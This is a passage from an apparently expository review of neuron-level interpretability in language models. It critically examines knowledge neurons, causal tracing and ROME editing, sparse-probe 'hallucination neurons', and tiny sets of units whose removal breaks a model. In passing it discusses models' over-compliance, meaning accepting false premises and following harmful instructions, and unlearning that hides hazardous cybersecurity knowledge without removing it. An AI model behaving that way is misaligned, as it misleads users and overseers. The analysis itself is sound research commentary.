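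The indirect effect of a state is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. In one example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise reduced the probability of the right answer, "Seattle", from 0.923 to 0.001.

Averaged over 1,000 facts, corruption lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues also found strong effects in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce the answer there. When they restored only the outputs of MLP blocks, the effect at the last subject token peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention blocks.

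Restoring a state tests sufficiency only in the "supplying" sense, so a large effect does not identify the layer responsible. Meng and colleagues partly addressed this by restoring a clean state while holding the later MLP blocks at that position to their corrupted outputs. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention blocks in the same way did not produce this pattern. Early states therefore seem to act through the middle MLP blocks, which makes those blocks necessary for the recovery.

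They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. This appears to conflict with the finding that BERT's knowledge neurons are mostly in the top layers. But the BERT search scored neurons only at the blank, so it could not have detected recall at the subject. The two models also differ in design.

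Causal tracing takes one forward pass for each combination of layer and token position, or 480 passes for a ten-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. As Hase and colleagues explain, researchers usually restore several adjacent layers together, often five or ten, which makes the location even less precise. The method therefore identifies a region of the network, and each MLP block in that region contains 6,400 neurons. This makes causal tracing the first step of a staged search, but Meng and colleagues did not go on to select neurons.

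Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), ties a fact to a pattern of activations across a whole MLP block, so it doesn't need a list of neurons either. It records the activations of all the block's neurons at the end of the subject's name and computes the output that would make the model give the new answer. Then it adds different multiples of a single correction vector to the neurons' output vectors, so that this pattern produces the desired output and the outputs for other patterns change as little as possible. On a standard set of 10,000 test facts, ROME produced the desired answer 99.8 percent of the time.

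### Whether tracing finds the best place to edit

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best there. Hase and colleagues tested this fact by fact in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each one. They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one at nine different layers, and scored an edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

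rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the edits, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in the rewrite score. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

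The figures for ROME make the case look stronger than it is. ROME's average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other tested layer except the last. Because nearly every edit succeeded, tracing had little variation to predict, and much of the 94.7 percent probably reflects the poor results at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other editing tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these conditions the choice of layer explained much less, 58.5 percent on average, which left more for tracing to explain. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points, on an artificial task that used the same noisy inputs as tracing.

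Hase and colleagues infer that tracing shows where information about a fact is present as the model runs, whereas editing shows where an intervention can override that information. Overriding it may be possible at many layers because each one adds to the same residual stream. In work on Gemma 4, the located layer also differed from the best layer to edit. Successful editing is therefore poor evidence of localisation, and this applies equally to the edits that Dai and colleagues made through knowledge neurons.

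The result challenges later researchers' use of Meng and colleagues' account more than the account itself. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, edits should succeed at many of those layers. Hase and colleagues also credit tracing with pointing to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. But their experiments rule out using a fact's trace to choose the layer at which to edit that fact, at least for short English prompts in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL.

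### Knowledge or patterns of words

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, asked whether the neurons hold anything that should be called knowledge. They used the same search to look for the BERT neurons behind a grammatical rule, the agreement between determiner and noun that requires "this horse" but "these horses".

The searches found two neurons for grammatical number, both in the last three layers. The singular neuron appeared in the searches for 93 percent of the word pairs with "this" and 75 percent of the pairs with "that". The plural neuron appeared for every pair with "these" or "those". Neither appeared in searches for the opposite number. Setting the plural neuron to zero also lowered the probability of plural words that were not used in the searches, such as "both" and "several". By the usual measures, grammar was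 as localised as facts, and in the same layers.

But suppressing the neurons hardly changed which word the model chose, even though it reliably shifted the probabilities. In one set of test sentences, BERT preferred the grammatical word in every sentence before the intervention and in 94.8 percent afterwards. This was the largest change in the four sets for which the paper gives figures. The paper also cites an evaluation of editing facts through knowledge neurons in two larger models, where success ranged from 1.66 to 47.86 percent.

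The plural neuron's effect was not purely grammatical either. Suppressing it made "scattered" less likely, because the word occurs more often with plural nouns, even though it can also modify a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues therefore describe the contents of MLP blocks as "token expression patterns", meaning regularities in which words occur together.

They made a similar argument against ROME. After they used ROME to change the capital of Canada to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After they changed who treats a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". In their larger tests, ROME made the requested change at least 96 percent of the time, but the change carried over to reversed statements and synonyms much less often.

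These failures are good evidence that the edits did not fully replace a fact, but weaker evidence about where the original fact was stored. A model could store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is Canada's capital" separately, each in a few neurons, so that editing one would not change the other. The grammar experiment doesn't rule out localisation either. It shows that the search can find neurons for a grammatical regularity, which is not a fact, so finding neurons for Dublin does not show that they hold knowledge about Dublin.

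### Whether a single fact has its own neurons

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) challenged localisation most directly in *Capability Localization*. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of 1,000 facts in four new ways and ran the knowledge-neuron search on GPT-J separately for every wording. The search selected an average of 15.3 neurons per prompt, and two wordings of the same fact shared only 37.3 percent of their neurons (the paper's introduction gives 27.5 percent). Between wordings, the top three layers from causal tracing overlapped by 32.7 percent, and the chains of connected components found by a third method overlapped by only 7.2 percent. In a rare test of sufficiency, they ran the model on only the selected chain, and it ranked the right answer first in 12.3 percent of cases.

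Huang and colleagues concluded from this that individual facts cannot be localised, which is too strong. Two random sets of 15 neurons from the roughly 459,000 in GPT-J would almost never share one, whereas these sets shared five or six. Dai and colleagues also expected the raw selections to differ between wordings, so they kept only the neurons common to most of them. The average of 15.3 neurons per selection suggests that Huang and colleagues compared selections before that filter. The overlap for layers is less impressive, since random choices of three layers out of 28 would overlap by about 11 percent.

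Their random control is a bigger problem for the defenders. Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer in 72.4 percent of cases, but zeroing random neurons lowered it in 82.6 percent. Doubling activations raised the probability in 85.1 percent of cases for selected neurons and 72.3 percent for random ones. These figures reflect only the direction of the change, so a drop of 0.001 counts as much as a drop of 0.5. The selected neurons may well have had larger effects, but the direction of the change alone clearly cannot validate a selection.

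Huang and colleagues proposed that capabilities can be localised even though facts cannot. They averaged each neuron's attribution scores over a whole dataset, such as school mathematics problems, and kept the neurons whose scores were far from the mean. In Llama-2-7B, the sets selected from two halves of the mathematics dataset overlapped by 96.42 percent. Each set contained about 0.14 percent of the MLP neurons, or roughly 500.

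This is not a fair comparison with the 37.3 percent for facts. An average over 800 problems is much more stable than a score from one prompt, so the overlap would rise even if the underlying units were no better localised. Many of the neurons selected for mathematics seem to serve language processing in general. Silencing the selected neurons lowered accuracy on judging film reviews by 37 points. It could not lower accuracy on the mathematics problems, because the model already scored zero on them. Silencing random neurons did little harm to the other tasks, so the selected neurons do matter.

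Other researchers responded to such problems by improving the search. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, turned questions into multiple-choice form, so that the answer is one letter and the method can handle long answers. They multiplied each neuron's attribution score by a factor that shrinks if the neuron also scores highly on many other questions, and removed neurons that merely promote option letters or common words. This left about 13 to 15 neurons per question in Llama-2-7B. They then compared the effect of these neurons on the question itself with their effect on unrelated questions:

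| Neurons selected by | School subjects: amplify | School subjects: suppress | Facts in six languages: amplify | Facts in six languages: suppress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.0 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Original knowledge-neuron score, adapted | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| Refined score | 4.4 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 36.0 |

A ratio of 1 means that the neurons affect unrelated questions as much as the intended one. On school subjects, amplifying the neurons chosen by the original score was therefore no more specific than amplifying random ones, while the refined score was clearly better. Part of that gain follows from the method, because it penalises neurons that recur across questions. And since the unrelated questions came from other fields, neurons that serve biology or Arabic in general would also do well on this measure. Chen and colleagues have good evidence for small groups of neurons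 specific to a topic or language, but not yet for neurons specific to one fact. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) applies the same kind of search to models that also process images. Its selected neurons were the best of those compared at suppressing the target fact, though an older method disturbed other facts less.

### Distributed but readable facts

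Recent work has revived interest in neurons, but not the claim that each fact has its own small set of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, which are separately trained networks that many researchers had adopted because they considered neurons too hard to interpret. "Sparse" is relative here, so the description can still include many neurons. For predictions in general, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, found that larger models need more neurons per token, but a smaller share of the total.

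On 23 November 2026, Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are distributed across many neurons but still interpretable.

One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributes the word "John" both when the model recalls the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it recalls the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron's contribution to the output is easy to understand, even though what activates it is obscure. The neuron isn't a store for either fact, since it contributes the same word to the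 recall of both.

Being readable and being confined to a few units are therefore separate properties. A neuron is readable if a person can describe what it contributes. A fact is confined to a few units if those units are necessary or sufficient for the model to recall it. Suppose the correct answer's logit is 3 above its nearest rival's, where 60 neurons each add 0.1 to this gap and the rest of the network reduces it by 3. All 60 neurons might be readable, but removing five of them would only shrink the gap to 2.5, and it would take 31 removals to change the answer.

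A network like this would produce much of the evidence in this dispute. Removing the top five neurons would lower the correct answer's probability more than removing five random neurons from the same layers, because most random neurons contribute nothing to the gap. The selected neurons would pass a matched random control without being necessary. Niu and colleagues saw this pattern when their interventions shifted probabilities but rarely changed the model's choice. Rewording the prompt could also slightly change the ranking of the 60 neurons, so that two searches returned different neurons that all contributed. This fits the low overlap between wordings that Huang and colleagues measured.

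The evidence thus supports the claim that knowledge neurons contribute to a fact and are often readable, but not that the four or so neurons a search returns are where the fact is stored. Removing those neurons may not delete the fact, because the remaining ones may still be enough to produce it. A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested methods meant to make models forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

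## Hallucination: neurons selected by a sparse probe

A language model hallucinates when it gives a fluent, confident answer that is false. If certain neurons behave differently when this happens, a developer could monitor them as a warning sign, or switch them off to try to prevent the false answer. Monitoring works if the neurons predict hallucination, but switching them off helps only if they contribute to it. The knowledge-neuron search scored neurons by their estimated effect on the output. The best-known search for hallucination neurons instead used a sparse probe, which selects neurons by how well they predict hallucination. Any claim that the selected neurons contribute to hallucination therefore depends on what happened when researchers altered them.

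### How a sparse probe selects neurons

A sparse probe uses at most k of a model's d neurons. There are about 7 × 10⁴⁸ ways to choose ten neurons from 348,160, the number in one of the models below, so researchers usually rank the neurons and keep the top k. Gurnee and colleagues describe several ranking rules besides the difference in mean activation. One is mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. Like the difference in means, it scores each neuron separately. Another rule fits one penalised probe to all the neurons together and ranks them by the size of their weights, so a neuron's rank depends on what information the other neurons already provide.

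Whichever rule they use, Gurnee and colleagues then fit a new probe on the k chosen neurons alone. Refitting matters because the penalty shrinks the original probe's weights, which can make the chosen neurons look less informative than they are. They repeat the procedure with values of k from 256 down to 1 to see how many neurons it takes to predict a feature well.

The neurons a probe selects also depend on the examples in its dataset. If a dataset for the feature "politician" contains only people's names, the probe can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for politics in general. If it contrasts politicians with random words, a neuron that responds to any kind of person can separate the two groups. Hallucination datasets have the same problem, since questions that a model gets wrong also tend to be harder and to concern more obscure subjects.

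A predictive neuron can also affect the model's performance. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that are active almost only on French text. Setting one of them to zero raised the model's average loss (its prediction error) on French by 8 percent in a model with about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2 percent in a model with about 524,000. They warn that probing gives limited insight into causes and that a sparse probe may leave out important neurons whose signal is redundant.

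### Why an L1 penalty keeps one of two similar neurons

The search for hallucination neurons used L1-penalised logistic regression. Let x be the list of neuron scores for one example, and let y be 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. The probe's estimated probability of a hallucination is p = σ(θ · x), where θ holds one weight per neuron and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the probe means finding the weights that minimise

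−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ Σ |θⱼ|

The first sum runs over the examples and measures how badly the probe fits the labels. The second runs over the neurons and adds λ times the absolute value of each neuron's weight. A neuron gets a nonzero weight only if moving the weight away from zero reduces the first sum faster than it increases the second, so most weights end up at exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer neurons with nonzero weights. Researchers often report its inverse, C = 1/λ.

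Suppose two neurons carry nearly the same signal, with values z and 0.99z on every example, and the best fit needs a combined contribution of 2z. Using only the first neuron takes a weight of 2, and using only the second takes a weight of 2.02. Splitting the contribution equally takes weights of 1 and 1.01, or 2.01 in total. The total weight is smallest when the probe uses only the first neuron, so it drops the second over a 1 percent difference in their values. If the second neuron's values were slightly larger in another sample, the probe would keep the second and drop the first.

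An L2 penalty is instead the sum of the squared weights. It gives the two neurons weights of about 1.01 and 1.00, because their squares add up to about 2, while the square of a single weight of 2 is 4. An L2 probe therefore keeps both neurons, but it also keeps nearly all the others, so it doesn't produce a short list.

The L1 probe predicts equally well whichever of the two neurons it keeps, so you can't tell from its accuracy that the choice was arbitrary. If both neurons push the output in the same direction, ablating only the selected one leaves the other's effect in place.

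### The H-Neurons search

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model answer general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, repeating each question ten times with random variation. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time without declining to answer. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to mark the tokens in each response that state the answer itself.

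They scored each neuron by its share of the MLP block's output, a measure known as CETT:

share of neuron i = |aᵢ| × ‖dᵢ‖ / ‖output‖

Here aᵢ is the neuron's activation, dᵢ is its output vector, and the double bars denote a vector's length. CETT measures only how much a neuron adds to the residual stream, although Gao and colleagues describe it as a measure of "causal efficacy". It does not account for the activation's sign or for whether the addition affects the answer.

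They averaged each neuron's score over the answer tokens and, separately, over the rest of the response. They labeled only the averages over wrong answers as hallucinations, and used the averages over correct answers and over the rest of every response as counterexamples. This makes the probe less likely to select neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact, or throughout any response.

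Gao and colleagues trained the L1 probe on neurons from all layers at once, without filtering them first, and kept those with positive weights. They chose C to maximise the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out responses and the model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. The suppression test therefore helped determine how many neurons were selected, and it favoured neurons that could be suppressed without lowering the model's accuracy. Scoring takes one forward pass per response, so most of the computation goes into generating at least 20,000 responses to find the 2,000 consistent questions.

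The search selected between 0.01 and 0.35 of every thousand neurons, or about 35 neurons in Gemma 3 4B and 9 in Llama-3.1-8B. On new TriviaQA responses, half of which were wrong, probes using the selected neurons were right 70.1 to 83.6 percent of the time, compared with 56.1 to 68.4 percent for probes using the same number of random neurons. The selected neurons also did better on biomedical questions, which were not in the training data. The one exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, where the probe was right 43.1 percent of the time with the selected neurons and 50.6 percent with random ones.

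Gao and colleagues then multiplied the selected neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They measured what they call over-compliance: accepting a false premise, adopting false statements from a supplied text, abandoning a correct answer when the user doubts it, and following harmful instructions. Compliance generally rose with the factor, with an average slope of about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If those slopes are in percentage points per unit of scaling, increasing the factor from 0 to 3 raised compliance by about 7 to 9 points on average.

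This is suggestive, but Gao and colleagues don't report a control in which they scaled random neurons. Tripling the activations of any few dozen neurons might make a model less careful. The four tests also don't measure ordinary factual errors. Gao and colleagues argue that hallucination is a kind of over-compliance, because the model supplies an answer when it should admit ignorance. If so, suppressing the neurons should reduce false answers to plain factual questions, and later researchers tested this.

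### Five tests of the selection

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the search on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. Each model has 34 layers of 10,240 MLP neurons, or 348,160 in total. The paper uses TriviaQA, the biomedical dataset BioASQ, and NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. With C fixed at 1, the probes selected between 2 and 9 neurons.

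The probe still detected hallucinations better than chance, but how well it did so varied by dataset. Cavus and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is chance. For Gemma 3 4B, the AUROC was 0.974 on BioASQ, 0.811 on TriviaQA and 0.628 on NQ-Open. For MedGemma 4B, the values were slightly lower but in the same order.

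They also say that their margins exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but the two margins measure different things. Theirs is AUROC minus 0.5, while the original is the difference in accuracy between selected and random neurons. Accuracy allows a closer comparison for Gemma 3 4B, which both groups tested. In both cases the probe learned from TriviaQA only:

| Test questions | Gao and colleagues, random neurons | Gao and colleagues, selected neurons | Cavus and colleagues, selected neurons |
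|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 62.0% | 76.9% | 71.2% |
| BioASQ | 56.0% | 71.0% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open | 59.7% | 70.7% | 65.3% |

The repeat used fewer neurons and did better on one dataset and worse on two. The labels also differed. Cavus and colleagues counted a refusal as an incorrect answer, so they put questions that the model always declined to answer in the hallucination class. Some of their neurons may detect refusals.

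Their main contribution is a set of five tests for whether a probe has localised a behaviour or merely predicted it. Where the table gives three results, they are for TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, in that order.

| Test | Warning sign | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with unselected neurons | More than about 30% of the selected neurons have a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with an unselected one | 7 of 10, 8 of 8, 4 of 4 |
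| Refitting on resampled data | Mean Jaccard overlap below 0.7 | 0.47, 0.69, 0.45 |
| Refitting with an L2 penalty | Fewer than 50% of the selected neurons are among the equally many top neurons | 10%, 25%, 0% |
| Suppressing and doubling the neurons | No fixed threshold; comparison with random neurons from the same layers | Suppression lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 2.4 points |
| Repeating the search on other datasets and models | Mean Jaccard overlap at or near zero | 0.29 for TriviaQA and BioASQ, 0.08 for TriviaQA and NQ-Open, 0 for BioASQ and NQ-Open |

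In total, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a close correlate outside the set. (For TriviaQA, this count comes from a separate run, which selected ten neurons instead of nine.) An L1 penalty chooses arbitrarily between neurons that are closely correlated. The result shows that the selected neurons are replaceable, but not that they are unusual in this. Showing that would require knowing how often a random neuron has a close correlate, since there are nearly 350,000 possible partners.

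The low agreement between L1 and L2 probably has the same cause. If a hundred neurons carry one signal, an L2 probe divides the weight among them, and each may rank below a neuron that has no duplicates. The disagreement doesn't show which ranking is closer to what the model uses. Testing that requires benchmarks with known answers.

Moving probes between datasets gives the strongest evidence of redundancy. The searches on NQ-Open and BioASQ selected no neurons in common, yet a probe trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, so two separate sets of neurons can both predict errors on the same questions. A few neurons did recur across searches. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 was selected on TriviaQA and BioASQ in Gemma, and again on BioASQ in MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues suggest it as a target for further work but did not ablate it alone.

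### Random neurons in the audit's causal test

Cavus and colleagues conclude that suppressing the selected neurons has a statistically significant effect beyond that of random neurons from the same layers. Their figures give the model's accuracy on 500 questions, averaged over five random seeds:

| Condition | Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B on BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 49.6% | 48.6% |
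| Selected neurons suppressed | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

On TriviaQA, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, but intervening on random neurons lowered it by 1.4. Only the difference of 1 point, or five questions in 500, can be attributed to the selection. In MedGemma, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while intervening on random neurons raised it by 1.8, a change twice as large.

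The significance tests don't support the conclusion either. They compare the model with the selected neurons suppressed to the unaltered model (p < 0.001 for Gemma and p = 0.026 for MedGemma), but never to the model with randomly chosen neurons altered. The random results have no error bars, so it is unclear how much they vary between random sets. A shift of 1.8 points suggests that this variation could easily exceed the effect of the selected neurons.

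The direction of the effect is also a problem for the original account. If these neurons caused false answers, suppressing them should have made the model more accurate. It became less accurate, and doubling the neurons' activations also lowered accuracy in both models. The original account could still fit these results if a less compliant model declined to guess and so lost some lucky answers. It could also fit because Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, not just those with positive weights, so their sets may include neurons that are more active on correct answers. But the results look at least as much like a small, general disruption of the model. Cavus and colleagues did not check whether the interventions harmed the model's other abilities, and they call this check the most important next step.

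### Other attempts to control false answers

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, ran a more direct version of the causal test in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They selected neurons separately for six kinds of task and set their activations to zero on 200 held-out questions of each kind. The hallucination rate rose by 0.19 percentage points, which is not a statistically significant change (p = 0.316). Tripling the activations also had almost no effect, and neither did the same interventions on random neurons.

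The same neurons had predicted errors fairly well on the kind of task used for training, with an average AUROC of 0.783 across five models, but the average fell to 0.563 on other kinds of task. Cavus and colleagues did find transfer, but their three datasets all consist of short factual questions. Vaddi and Vaddi included legal cases, moral judgements, financial news sentiment and flaw detection in computer code. They counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, so some of their neurons may track which option the model chose. This could explain why one probe trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgements, far worse than chance.

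In medical models, the signal that predicts false answers is spread widely across a layer's neurons. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, fitted a probe at every layer of three medical models and one general one. In each model, they took the layer that best predicted false answers and ranked its neurons by how well each separated false from correct answers. The ranking helped only for sets smaller than about 50 neurons. By about 300, random sets from the same layer predicted false answers equally well. In the medical model BioMistral-7B, 500 random neurons gave an AUROC of 0.807, compared with 0.769 for the whole layer, probably because a probe with thousands of inputs fits noise.

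Gao and colleagues' original comparison used a few dozen selected neurons and a few dozen random ones, the range where selection helps most. Their result therefore shows that a few neurons are enough to predict many hallucinations, but not that only a few carry the information. Vankadaru and colleagues also found that raw activations worked about as well as CETT, with AUROCs almost always within 0.003 of each other. Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, altering the selected neurons did not reliably reduce hallucination or work meaningfully better than altering random ones.

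One study does report that changing the activity of selected neurons affects hallucination in the expected direction. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had models write academic references from memory and checked each author list, title, venue, year and identifier. They searched 1.77 million neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for those that predict an error in each field. They used an elastic net, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties and tends to keep similar neurons together, and stability selection, which keeps only neurons that recur over repeated fits. Suppressing the selected neurons made the references more accurate, amplifying them made the references worse, and ablating random neurons did not improve the references.

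This is better causal evidence than the scaling experiment in *H-Neurons*, because it measures the errors themselves and includes a random control. It doesn't show that the choice of penalty made the difference, since the task was also much narrower. Probes trained on one field of a reference performed near chance on the others, with AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.59. There may well be neurons that contribute to invented author names but none for hallucination in general.

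### Text-detection neurons in frozen BERT

Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) also tested whether predictive units are causal, but on a different task, telling machine-written text from human writing. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, they recorded BERT-base's residual stream at an extra token added to the start of every text, which gave 768 numbers in each of 12 layers, or 9,216 in all. They call these numbers neurons, but they are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons.

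For each of six text generators, the study fitted an L1 probe 15 times on different parts of 7,500 texts and kept the units that appeared in at least 12 fits. This left 45 to 62 units per generator. New probes that read only these units were 86.5 to 97.2 percent accurate, compared with 90.5 to 98.8 percent for probes that read all units. The whole study took seven to eight hours on a laptop.

To test the units causally, Blicharz and Grunwald altered their values and recorded the verdict of an L2 probe that reads all 9,216 units. The ranges cover the six generators:

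| Intervention | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| Insert values from machine text into human text: verdicts that flip | 1.07–8.15% | 0.08–0.79% |
| Insert values from human text into machine text: verdicts that flip | 0.65–5.74% | 0.07–0.77% |
| Replace values with their average: accuracy lost | 0.03–1.06 points | 0.00–0.06 points |

Inserting the units flipped the probe's verdict 10 to 16 times as often as inserting random ones, and the paper concludes that the units are sufficient to determine the verdict. "Sufficient" is too strong, because more than 90 percent of the verdicts stayed the same. The units are not necessary either, since replacing their activations with averages lowered performance by at most 0.11 points for five of the six generators.

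A more serious problem is that none of these interventions changed BERT's computation. Blicharz and Grunwald edited the recorded activations and passed them to the L2 probe without running BERT again, so a change in layer 3 had no effect on layer 4. The probe's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, so changing inputs with large weights must change the score. The experiment shows that two probes trained on the same texts rely on some of the same inputs. It is not an exact test of BERT, which the study did not use to predict who wrote a text.

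The study is more useful as evidence about selection. Its L1 fits selected similar neurons, with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.67 to 0.76 per generator, but the overlap depended on the amount of data. In a preliminary comparison with the same penalty, it was 0.46 to 0.62 with 2,000 texts and 0.68 to 0.75 with 7,500. Part of this rise occurs because larger samples from a limited pool share more texts. Even so, too little data may partly explain the overlaps of 0.45 to 0.69 that Cavus and colleagues found with at most 2,000 questions per dataset.

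Changing the ranking rule had a much larger effect than changing the sample. When Blicharz and Grunwald ranked each unit by its own AUROC, the resulting sets overlapped with the L1 sets by only 0.05 to 0.19. For text from the generator MPT-30B, this rule selected 784 units, while the L1 probe selected about 61. The paper reports accuracy losses of 6.9 points for the larger set and 0.05 for the smaller one. It attributes these losses to removing all the other units, but the L1 figures match its earlier results for removing the selected units, so both losses very probably come from removing the selected units. There is no random control for a set of 784, but the larger loss is what we would expect from the example of the two similar neurons, since the L1 list leaves out the duplicates and the probe keeps working until they are removed too.

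## Whole-model performance: which units cannot be removed and how many must be kept

Each search described so far was for the units behind one behaviour, such as recalling a capital city or giving a false answer. Other researchers have looked for units that matter to everything a language model does. Some ask how few units they must remove to break the model, and others ask how many they must keep for it to work normally. Removing just three units can break a model that needs tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons for every token.

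Both groups measure how well the model predicts text. The loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always splits its probability evenly among ten tokens, including the correct one, has a perplexity of 10.

### Breaking a model with a few units

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of units whose removal makes perplexity at least ten times as high. Their search has two stages:

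1. They add strong random noise to the vectors that represent the input tokens and record how far each unit's activation moves from its value on the clean text. A unit's score is the average size of this change over 100 noisy runs.
2. They set the highest-scoring unit to zero, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, until perplexity has risen tenfold.

The score measures only how strongly a unit reacts to its input, but each step of the second stage tests a whole set exactly. The search ranks units from all layers together, without first narrowing by layer. It needs only one text of 30 tokens and fewer than 150 forward passes, including 101 for the scores and one for each set tested.

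Qin and colleagues ran it on 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The sets contained between 3 and 45 units, and removing three units was enough to break six of the models. In Gemma-7B, removing three units raised perplexity from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹. (The abstract attributes this jump to a 72-billion-parameter model, but in the results, the perplexity of that model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, rose from 10 to about 22,400.) A model that gave every token in Gemma's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of about 256,000. The damaged Gemma does much worse than this because it assigns high probability to the wrong tokens.

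Not every model had such a weak point. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct needed 45 removals, and its perplexity then rose only from 7 to 101. When Qin and colleagues set the threshold at a hundredfold increase instead, the search had not reached it after 1,000 units. Either this model has no tiny critical set, or the ranking doesn't find one.

Performance collapses suddenly as critical units are removed. On the question "What is the capital of France?", one 70-billion-parameter model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 after one removal, 0.46 after two, and 0.000005 after three, when more than 30,000 tokens ranked above it. For two smaller models, Qin and colleagues tested every subset of the four critical units. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose perplexity is normally 17.9, removing any three of the four never raised it above 25, while removing all four raised it to 1.6 million. Any one of the four units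 is enough to keep the model working, which is the same kind of redundancy as in the max(a, b) network. Because of this redundancy, ablating units one at a time would have made all four look nearly irrelevant.

The subset test also shows that these two sets are minimal, but it doesn't show that they are the smallest in the network. The larger sets may not even be minimal, because the stopping rule guarantees only that the last unit added was needed.

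Qin and colleagues report finding the same units in a model with any text longer than about ten tokens. In one model, sixteen passages in five languages each gave a set of three units. Removing the units found in one model also breaks closely related models. Removing the seven units found in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from the original Llama-3-70B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, raised its perplexity from 4 to 33,000,000. The dependence on these units therefore arises in pretraining, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

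### What the paper counts as a neuron

The paper describes its result as three neurons out of more than 1.1 billion in a 72-billion-parameter model. That total is a poor guide to how rare the critical units are, because the model has only about 2.4 million MLP neurons and the paper never defines what the total includes. All the model's linear projections (the matrices that the attention and MLP blocks multiply by) have about 6.9 million outputs at one token position. The reported total is more than 160 times that, and the totals implied for the other models are too large by a similar factor. Qin and colleagues therefore most likely counted each activation once per token position, over on the order of a hundred positions, though their search text has only 30 tokens.

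Nor are the critical units MLP neurons in the usual sense. Most of them lie in the first and last layers, in what the paper calls the down-projection. This is the matrix made up of the output vectors dᵢ, which turns a block's neuron activations into its output. An activation there is most naturally one coordinate of the block's output:

output coordinate j = a₁d₁ⱼ + a₂d₂ⱼ + … + aₙdₙⱼ

Setting it to zero cancels what each of the block's thousands of neurons adds to that coordinate, which makes the result less surprising.

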